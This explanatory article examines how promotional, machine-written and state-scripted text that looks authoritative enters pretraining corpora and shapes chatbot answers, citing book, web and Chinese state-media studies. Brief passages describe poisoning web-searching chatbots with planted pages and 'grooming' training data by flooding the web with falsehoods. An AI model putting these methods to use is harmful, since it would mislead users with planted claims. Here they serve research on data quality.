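# Authoritative-looking low-quality sources in pretraining data and how language models weigh them

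## What the problem is and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text, most of it copied from the web. What they can state about a topic depends heavily on what those collections contain. Careful writing is plentiful on well-covered topics, but on others most of the text is promotional, machine-written, retracted or scripted by a government, and much of it still looks like a textbook, a journal article or a news report. Researchers disagree about what a model learns on such topics and whether training teaches it to distinguish good text from poor.

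Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether a little-known herb cures bladder infections. Few trials of the herb exist, and most of the books that mention it come from sellers or from software. The market for herbal books makes this plausible. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, scanned 558 paperbacks that appeared in Amazon's "Herbal Remedies" category between January and September 2025. Its report, *82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*, found that a language model had probably written the sample text of 455 of them. The category's bestseller for most of that summer, *The Natural Healing Handbook*, came with an author's biography and praise from several herbalists, but the company concluded that neither the author nor the herbalists exist. In another book, the narrator's mother takes echinacea and recovers from infections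 that medicine could not treat. Studies offer a little evidence for echinacea, but the book's claim goes far beyond it.

The 82% figure calls for some caution because the company profits from alarm about machine-written text and scanned only previews, not whole books. The suspect books also often cover the same familiar plants (chamomile appears in 175 of them), so books on a truly obscure herb may be scarce as well as poor.

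### How a model comes by its knowledge

Most of what a chatbot can state without looking anything up comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that does come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total loss over all the text.

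That formula has no term for truth. Suppose 100 books contain a sentence that begins "The herb relieves", and 90 continue with "infection" and 10 with "nothing". If the preceding text gives no hint of the kind of book, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.9 to "infection" and 0.1 to "nothing". When there is a hint, such as a publisher's name or a breathless style, the loss is lowest if the model assigns different probabilities for different kinds of book. A source cue is a feature like these, from which a model could infer how reliable a text is.

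Training text on rare topics affects a model less. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on uncommon facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to its frequency in the training text, so later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. Training may also penalize a generic guess less than the right answer. In their example, a model may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because such a person was most likely to have been one. A similar guess about a medicinal herb would be that it "boosts immunity".

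The collection of text used for pretraining is called the corpus. Many developers disclose little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models together with the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the corpus. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. They blocked spam and adult sites and dropped pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team then ranked these with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, so that they could leave out low scorers and include high scorers several times.

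None of these steps checks a claim against evidence. Deleting near-copies reduces verbatim repetition, but if ten books make the same claim in different words, all ten versions can remain. In the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, web pages supplied 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The crawl stopped at the end of 2024, so it could not have included the herbals of 2025, though it could have included older pages of the same kind.

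Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model answers. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards, many of them for answers that a program could check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this stage at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining total. That leaves little room to correct obscure facts one at a time, but Badhe and colleagues report that post-training can lead models to hedge on obscure questions or decline to answer them.

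A closed-book answer relies only on what the model learned in training. Many chatbots also use retrieval, fetching documents when a question is asked and placing them in the prompt, the text the model responds to. The reader who asks about the herb usually cannot tell from the prose alone which kind of answer they received.

### Data voids

A "data void" is a topic on which good text is missing. The term comes from research on search engines and was coined in 2018 by Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for the name brought up mainly pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone with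 an agenda and some skill at search optimisation could have added their own page to those results.

The 2018 report lists three types of void. Manipulators exploit one type just after breaking news and another around loaded search terms, such as "black on white crime", a phrase that few people outside white supremacist circles used on their websites. The third reflects prejudice in society and involves no manipulator, as when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men. Golebiewski and boyd's revised edition of *Data Voids* has five types. It keeps breaking news and problematic queries, and adds newly coined terms that manipulators promote, outdated terms that reputable writers have abandoned, and fragmented concepts, where different wordings for one subject lead to separate bodies of text. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people behind the new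 terms were building a whole ecology of material around each term, rather than trying to send readers to a single website, so that a curious reader would keep finding more.

A chatbot that retrieves web pages is also exposed to voids of this kind. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) imagine a parent asking about "Ulvexa", an invented supplement described only on its seller's own pages. In their experiments, they planted one page per topic, and the page's content or link appeared in 31% of chatbot responses. They also point out that a search results page shows the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, while a chatbot's fluent answer hides it.

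A void in a training corpus stays as it is once the crawl ends, while a search void can open with a news event and close within days as reporters publish. One new page can fill a search void at once, but the same page among billions in a corpus would normally have little effect on the model, if the survey by Badhe and colleagues is right about rare facts. The web and the corpus can also have different gaps. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages. A good page on the herb may therefore be easy for a reader to find but absent from the next model's training data. A search engine can also reveal a gap by returning no results, whereas a model always has some most probable next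 token, so its output need not reveal a gap in its corpus.

The explanation for a chatbot's error also depends on which kind of void is involved. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) distinguishes "grooming", in which someone floods the web with falsehoods to get them into training data, from the simpler case in which a chatbot searches for an obscure claim and finds only pages by the people who made it up.

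### Wrong, authoritative-looking, or merely numerous

Complaints about bad training data often fail to distinguish three properties of a source: its claims may be wrong, it may look authoritative, and text like it may dominate by volume. Any of these can occur without the others. The automatically generated pages about Harrold-Oklaunion look like reference works and crowd out everything else, but Golebiewski and boyd do not suggest that they are false. The pages are mass-produced, meaning made cheaply in bulk with little checking, which may do no harm when the subject is a town's weather.

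False text can dominate a topic without looking respectable. In November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town's name to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, before there was much reliable reporting. The claim came to look authoritative later that day, when Newsweek reported that far-right media were blaming Antifa and search engines cut off the headline before the words about far-right media.

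Training data can also include plenty of good text on the same subject as wrong, authoritative-looking text. Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune on chatbot-written guides to wild mushrooms, which carried the names of apparent experts and could have led a forager to eat a deadly mushroom. Sound field guides exist too, so training data with both kinds would at least include the correct advice. The herbals are a worse case because they may combine all three properties: doubtful claims, invented experts and large numbers.

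Accurate text can be informal and outnumbered. Among 518 reviews of *The Natural Healing Handbook*, Originality.ai found only one reader who had guessed that a machine wrote the book. That reader was probably right, but the comment was one informal line among hundreds of favourable reviews. Neither a filter that rewards formal prose nor a count of opinions would favour it.

### Three meanings of "weigh"

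Whether a model "weighs" its sources well depends on what the word means, and researchers have measured at least three things under it.

Weighing a source can mean how much a model learns from it during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) say a model "internalizes" a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist to go to Rome to see it. They ask whether a model internalizes more from a Wikipedia article than from a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with made-up people. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on conflicting biographies of the same person, some in the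 style of a newspaper and some in the style of a novel. Afterwards, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of test statements, compared with about 50% expected if it had no preference. This modest preference was measured after a short round of further training, not after pretraining alone.

"Weigh" can also refer to the closed-book answer a model gives, which is separate from what it learns because a model can absorb two accounts and output only one. In the example of the 100 books, a model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has learned something from both kinds of book. If the chatbot always outputs the most probable token, it will answer "infection" every time, so the account in nine-tenths of the books appears in all of the answers. The answer can also depend on the form of the question, including its language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State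 Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

The remaining sense concerns documents in the prompt, which the model reads without any change to its parameters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, place or product. They attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account, and recorded how the label changed the models' answers. Most models tended to favour the agencies and newspapers, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Because the subjects were fictional, nothing the models had learned about them in training could affect the answers, but this also means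 the result cannot show what the models would have absorbed from a corpus full of herbals.

### Four views

On what a model takes away from a topic with mostly poor coverage, researchers hold or imply four views:

- Repetition decides: the claim that appears most often in the corpus becomes the model's answer, a danger that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes for misinformation in general and Waight and colleagues for state-controlled media.
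- Scattered errors lose to the truth, because unrelated mistakes do not reinforce one another, although Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that this advantage disappeared when the false answers followed a consistent rule.
- Models learn which kinds of text to trust, because source cues help them to predict other text, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose.
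- Curation removes the problem before training, because developers can filter out poor documents and repeat good ones.

These views can all be partly right, but they lead to different expectations about the herb. If models repeat the most frequent claim, the model will recommend the herb for infections because most of the books do. If scattered errors have little influence, the outcome depends on whether the books' errors are independent, and the Amazon herbals give some reason to doubt that they are. "Take control of your health" appeared 83 times in their sales summaries, and three versions of one book came out under the same author's name within a week. Mistakes that come from a shared template or doctrine are coherent errors, the kind that Krestnikov's models failed to reject. If models learn which kinds of text are reliable, the outcome depends largely on whether training has taught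 them to discount sales pitches or to credit anything laid out like a handbook, even one with invented experts. If curation works, the model will have seen few of these books and may have learned almost nothing about the herb, so a closed-book answer could still be a generic guess.

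## How much poor but authoritative-looking text there is

Researchers have not counted all the unreliable text that looks reliable, but they have measured some kinds of it: machine-written books and web pages, automatic translations into small languages, and news from government-controlled outlets. Most of these counts are based on who or what produced a text, because a detector or a list of web addresses can identify that easily. Counts of false claims are rarer and smaller because someone has to check the claims against evidence. Retracted journal articles are another source, since they still look like science after the journal has withdrawn the finding.

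### Books

About 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, obtained these totals by querying Amazon's advanced search for each month in each of its 30 book categories. The search tool gives exact totals only below 1,000 and rounds those above 10,000 to the nearest 10,000, so the economists added up 148 subcategories for the seven largest categories. Later writers, including Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, took the finding that releases tripled from this work.

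Amazon disputes the growth. It said that its internal metrics did not show so large a rise but would not share them, according to FlowingData's (2026) summary of a New York Times report on the work. Reimers and Waldfogel also found no surge in copyright registrations up to 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the standard identifying numbers for books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Many self-publishers never apply for either, so these records do not refute the Amazon totals, but they suggest that the influx was largely confined to Amazon. It may since have begun to appear in ISBN records. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 38.7% rise in self-published American titles with ISBNs in 2025.

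To find out how much of the growth came from language models, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, a commercial detector. They counted a book as AI if the detector flagged any of the preview as machine-written. The share was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. They also estimated the share without a detector, by assuming that language models account for every release above the 2022 monthly average, m. The AI share in a month with n releases is then (n − m)/n. With 300,000 releases against an average of 100,000, that gives two-thirds, close to the detector-based figure.

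Most of the fastest growth was in nonfiction. Releases in the busiest month of 2025 were 9.1 times those in the busiest month of 2022 for travel, 5.3 times for self-help and 4.5 times for computing.

A preview can mislead, since an author may write the opening and leave the rest to a model. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead scanned the full text of 14,419 genre-fiction ebooks, nearly all self-published, that went on sale between January 2023 and March 2026. They used the detector Pangram, which divides a text into windows and labels each one, and classed a book as having substantial AI text if more than 25% of its windows were flagged. Such books made up 20.0% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days after release. Another 17.1% had some flagged windows, but no more than 25%.

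In a test on 566,745 texts, the version of Pangram they used had a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14%. But false positives add up over a long book. If a novel has 200 windows, each with an independent 0.04% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. The group with a little flagged text therefore probably includes some books that people wrote unaided, but false flags alone could hardly push a book past 25% flagged text.

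The two studies' figures, 20% and over 60%, differ partly because the studies cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included nonfiction and counted any AI text in the preview, and their figure of over 60% is for 2025 alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled more than three years of fiction and dropped titles whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, which removed listings with practically no sales. That filter probably lowered the AI share, because machine-written books have few readers. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, they averaged 5.9 reader ratings, compared with 81.9 for human-written books, though the AI books were also newer. For training data, the share of the catalogue matters more than the share of sales, because programs that collect text in bulk don't take sales into account.

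### Books that give health advice

The fiction figures show scale rather than error, because novels don't offer medical advice. The largest count of doubtful claims in books concerns cancer. For *Selling Misleading “Cancer Cure” Books on Amazon* (2024), Zenone, van Schalkwyk and colleagues searched Amazon for "cancer cure" on 3 August 2023 and examined the first 1,000 English-language results. They judged 494 of them misleading, including 23 of the 33 on the first page, because the title or description offered a scientifically unsupported treatment as a way to cure or meaningfully treat cancer. Of the 494, 189 presented their remedy as scientifically proven.

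One researcher classified the books, and a second, working blind, rechecked a tenth of the decisions and disagreed with none. Neither read the books. Searching for "cancer cure" also turns up disproportionately many books by sellers of cures, so the proportion for books about cancer in general is likely to be lower. The search took place eight months after ChatGPT's release, when machine-written text was still uncommon in new ebooks and almost absent from older ones, so people probably wrote most of these books.

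*82% of Amazon “Herbal Remedies” Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written* counts the herbals that were likely written by AI but does not count false claims. Originality.ai scanned only paperbacks with an average rating of at least four stars, which left out at least three-quarters of the herbals published in those months. The titles it lists hint at the books' content. Nineteen refer to Alfredo Bowman, who promoted herbal treatments for cancer and AIDS under the name Dr. Sebi, and ten to Barbara O'Neill, an alternative practitioner who is not allowed to give medical advice in New South Wales. Books that follow the same teacher are likely to repeat the same errors.

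There is even less evidence on foraging guides. In a quick search of Amazon, 404 Media, a technology news site, found several guides that a chatbot had probably written, including two by an "Edwin J. Smith" who had no other presence online. ExplorersWeb's *Mushroom Foragers Warned Against AI-Generated Guides* reports that a detector scored samples from four books as 100% AI. One book advised readers to identify mushrooms by smell and taste, which could kill a reader. These cases show that such guides can be dangerous, but not how many there are.

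Readers' complaints are not a reliable measure of how much poor but authoritative-looking text there is. Dibia analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 5.7% of the reviews of gardening books, the reviewer suspected that a machine had written the book, but that is only about eight reviews, and the reviewers may be wrong.

None of these researchers checked whether the books had entered a training corpus. Authors have sued developers for copying books to train models, as in the American case Kadrey v. Meta, so collections of books do reach some models, but those collections may not have included self-published herbals. A crawler with access to Amazon's sales pages, which display descriptions and free previews, could also collect the claims in a book's blurb without the rest of the book.

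### The web

Web text has a closer link to training, because researchers can sample Common Crawl, the archive that supplied web pages for Olmo 3 and many other corpora. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of such pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

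The team corrected these figures for detector error. In its simplest form, the correction works as follows. Suppose a detector flags a fraction s of machine-written pages and a fraction f of human-written ones. If the true share of machine-written pages is p, the detector will flag

q = sp + f(1 − p), so that p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate (f) from pages published before 2022, since hardly any of them can contain text from a language model, and its detection rate (s) from test documents of known origin. If a hypothetical detector flagged 26% of pages, caught 95% of machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest, the true machine-written share would be about 21%. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and allowed the error rates to vary, for instance by language. Their 95% range is 22.9% to 24.4%, which could still be too narrow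 if machine-written pages on the web are harder to recognise than the test documents.

About four-fifths of the growth came from sites with few links from other well-connected sites. In the most central tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% in the least central tier, which includes hair salons and dog-walking services. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. Much of the new text is therefore probably small-business copy that readers are unlikely to mistake for a reference work. News is less affected, at least in the United States. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

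The share of machine-written text in training data could be higher or lower than the quarter estimated for crawled pages. The estimate counts pages regardless of length, and developers discard most of what a crawl contains, as Olmo 3's developers did.

### Small languages

Where a language has little text online, a few prolific sources can supply much of its corpus. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages in 101 languages. Of roughly 144,000 pages, 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which software had mistaken for Yiddish. To find the translations, the team looked for web addresses containing a Yiddish language code on sites that offered automatic versions in many languages. They then ran a second language-identification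 program and inspected hundreds of sites and sample pages by hand. The true share of translations may be higher, because the search could have missed pages without such an address.

Machine translation can garble the language while keeping the facts intact, so these pages are poorly written but not necessarily false. There is also a lot of good Yiddish outside the crawl. Katz and colleagues assembled 915 million words of it, mostly from some 12,000 digitised books. mC4 has about 300 million words labelled as Yiddish, including the machine translations and the Hebrew.

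State media are another large source of text in some small languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called WorldStateMedia from two filtered collections of Common Crawl pages, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. They compared each page's web address with a list of outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence, and found 118 million matching articles. These outlets supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Both figures include public broadcasters with editorial independence, so the table below separates out the controlled outlets. Its last column is the product of the other two.

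| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |

About one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from a controlled outlet, but the label does not identify which government controls it. The US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, has been on the list as controlled since 2025, along with China's Xinhua. Controlled outlets can also report many things accurately. Larger languages have more text from other sources, so the state's share is smaller, at 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. However, matching addresses misses state-scripted articles on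 other sites. Waight and colleagues looked for these in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another multilingual corpus.

### Which sites let crawlers in

The mix of text in a crawl also depends on which sites allow crawlers. Many sites publish a robots.txt file, which sets out the pages that crawlers may fetch, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The study looked for rules about 63 AI-related crawlers and other programs. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the 3,179 reputable sites barred at least one of these programs from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites. In September 2023, the rate for reputable sites was 23%.

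Those percentages leave out sites with no valid file, which are more common among the misinformation sites. Including every working site lowers the rates to about 58% and 7%. The rules also differ by crawler. For a corpus made from Common Crawl, the important rules are those for CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

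A difference that large could considerably increase the share of misinformation in a crawl. Suppose 100 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites all publish the same amount. If 45 of the reputable sites and one of the misinformation sites block CCBot, misinformation sites account for 17% of what is published but 26% of what the crawler collects.

The rules do not show what text a developer has. Some crawlers ignore them, and a new rule does not remove pages that Common Crawl saved years earlier. A publisher can bar a developer's crawler but license its articles to that developer, or the articles may appear on other sites that have no such rule. A developer may also have less than the rules suggest, because some sites block crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt file permits. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 16.9% of the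 reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites refused both.

WorldStateMedia provides more direct evidence, because its articles come from pages that Common Crawl did collect. From late 2016 to mid-2024, about 60% of the English state-media pages in each crawl came from controlled outlets. By mid-2025 the figure was 93%. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but with the 2022 classification the controlled share still reaches 82%. The shift affects a tiny part of the English web, since state media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but it supports the idea that voluntary rules can remove better sources faster than worse ones.

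### From averages to a single topic

None of these figures gives the proportion of false text about one herb, and detecting machine-written text is part of the difficulty. Both book studies used Pangram and the web estimate used an open version of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods would be. Detectors can also fail badly outside English. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15% of the non-English machine-written text in a multilingual test, so they applied it only to English pages.

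Even a perfect detector would not distinguish false pages from accurate ones. If a pharmacist asks a chatbot to tidy up an accurate leaflet and puts the result online, the page belongs in the 24%. People also write a great deal of misleading text without help. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to assess the prevalence of false or misleading…* (Rose, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of British practitioners of reiki, reflexology and similar therapies in late 2023. GPT-4 read up to 30 pages from each site and listed any claims that lacked scientific support. It found at least one on 704 of 725 sites. Four people then independently checked a sample with 23 relevant pages. On average, they identified 39.5 misleading claims and wrongly flagged 4.8, compared with 36 and two for the model.

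A site needed only one bad claim to count among the 704, so the result does not mean that 97% of the text was wrong. The method is still closer to what a topic-level count requires than any survey of machine-written text is, because Rose and colleagues started from a public register of practitioners and judged individual claims.

For the herb and bladder infections, researchers would have to start with the final training mix, after all filtering, rather than Amazon's catalogue or a raw crawl. They would search it for the herb's common and Latin names. Someone who knows the clinical evidence would record whether each document asserts that the herb cures infections, denies it or does not address the question, and a second reader would repeat part of the work to measure disagreement. The researchers would need to give extra weight to documents that the developer included several times. They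 would need to group reworded copies, because fifty versions of a seller's page are not fifty independent opinions. They would also have to note what each document looks like, such as a sales page, a handbook or a journal article, to tell whether the false claims look more authoritative than the corrections.

Outsiders could do this for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. For a commercial chatbot with an undisclosed corpus, only the developer could.

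## The view that repetition decides

If repetition decides what a model answers, evidence and expertise matter only through their effect on how often people publish a claim. The argument for this view starts with the loss that pretraining minimises.

### Why a model reproduces the proportions of its data

In the example of the 100 books, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the proportions of the books. To see why, suppose 1,000 documents contain the words "Against infections, the remedy", followed by "works" in 950 documents and "fails" in 50. Nothing else differs between the two groups. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "works", which leaves 1 − p for "fails". The loss is −log p on each of the 950 documents and −log(1 − p) on each of the 50, so the average loss, known as the cross-entropy, is

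L(p) = −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.95/p + 0.05/(1 − p) = 0, so 0.95(1 − p) = 0.05p, and p = 0.95.

The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so there is no other minimum. With natural logarithms, the average loss at a few values of p is:

| Probability of "works" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.215 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 |
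| 0.99 | 0.240 |
| 0.999 | 0.346 |

Ignoring the 50 dissenting documents would raise a model's total loss, because confident wrong predictions are penalized heavily. At p = 0.999, each "fails" document adds 6.9 nats to the total.

Training reaches the minimum gradually. In a simple model with only these two endings, a single score determines p. Each "works" document raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, and each "fails" document lowers it in proportion to p. At p = 0.5, the upward adjustments total 475 units and the downward ones 25, so p rises. At p = 0.95, each total is 47.5 and the score stops changing.

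The result assumes that nothing in the preceding text distinguishes the 950 documents from the 50. Suppose that 940 of the "works" documents and five of the "fails" documents are sales pages, while the remaining 10 "works" and 45 "fails" documents are clinical trial reports. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns "works" a probability of 940/945, or 0.995, on a sales page and 10/55, or 0.18, in a trial report. A chatbot's answer is neither a sales page nor a trial report, and the calculation does not show which probability it will follow.

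The view that models learn which kinds of text to trust is incompatible with the assumption that claims have no distinguishing features, since source cues are such features. The view that scattered errors lose to the truth conflicts with the idea that each claim stands alone. Krestnikov tests this second view with right and wrong answers that are equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 0.5.

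Real models do retain conflicting claims. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on conflicting versions of the same facts, which means they trained the models further on a small, specialised set of texts. GPT-2 XL then gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The other three models also gave them nearly equal probabilities, and each version ranked among the two most probable continuations in 74% to 89% of trials. The calculation predicts a near-even split for two equally common claims, but this result cannot confirm that a claim with a 19-to-1 majority would get a probability of 0.95.

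*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question correlates with the number of related documents in its corpus, and that removing those documents before training lowers accuracy. The removal experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, because well-documented facts could be easier for some other reason. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala prove that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must make up some facts, at a rate tied to the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

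### State wording in Chinese training data

The fullest test of this view outside the laboratory concerns China, where the government supplies newspapers with scripts and many of them print the same text. Waight and colleagues (Nature, May 2026) report six studies that trace such text from the training corpus to the chatbot.

The study compared 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, with the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 85.6% and 94.8% of them involved copying.

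The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned national leaders or political institutions, but stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. The team points out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. However, that comparison counts the state's wording wherever it was copied, but counts Wikipedia documents only by web address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

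Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. This suggests that official phrasing has spread through the Chinese web and often enters a corpus without being attributed to the state.

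Even at 24%, scripted text is a minority, so its share alone does not explain why a model would adopt the government's account. But the other 76% is not all opposition, because state-controlled papers also write their own articles and censorship removes criticism. Opinion on a topic could therefore favour the government far more than the share of scripted text suggests, though the study did not measure this.

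CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data. To find out whether commercial models had seen state text, the researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished it from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the original. Five models from the two companies reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases closely enough to count as memorised. These rates were at least as high as the rates for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

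Official language is formulaic, so a model might complete a phrase correctly without having memorised it. To test this, the researchers checked how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX. Only one ending appeared for 6% of the state openings, compared with 44% of the openings from other web text, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The researchers consider repetition the more likely explanation. The test is good evidence that the models were trained on this wording, but a model that can complete a slogan does not necessarily give the slogan's position when answering a question.

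### Changing the training text

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training data, so only it can show that state text causes a change in answers. They continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13b, whose original corpus contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received scripted news. Another received unscripted articles from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. A third received CulturaX documents with no sign of state wording. Every version then went through the same short post-training in English.

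The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. If the added training had no effect, the new version's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

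All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Since each version was trained on the same number of documents, the difference must come from their content, perhaps from the consistency of the scripts. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. Among other languages, it was strongest in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in English.

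A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese reduced the effect of the scripted news. Those examples were ordinary instructions with no corrections about Chinese politics, so even general post-training in the right language can weaken what a model learned from repeated text.

### Audits of commercial chatbots

If commercial models absorbed Chinese state text in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, which was preregistered, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine research assistants comparing them could not tell which had been written in Chinese. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the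 time, close to chance, on other questions.

In further comparisons judged by a language model, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party were again more favourable in Chinese.

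These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, because the researchers varied the language and kept the question the same. They cannot show that state media caused the difference. A general tendency towards praise in Chinese is unlikely to explain it, since answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. But people writing in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China for reasons that have little to do with scripts. The Llama experiment somewhat supports this explanation, because CulturaX text without state wording also made the answers more favourable.

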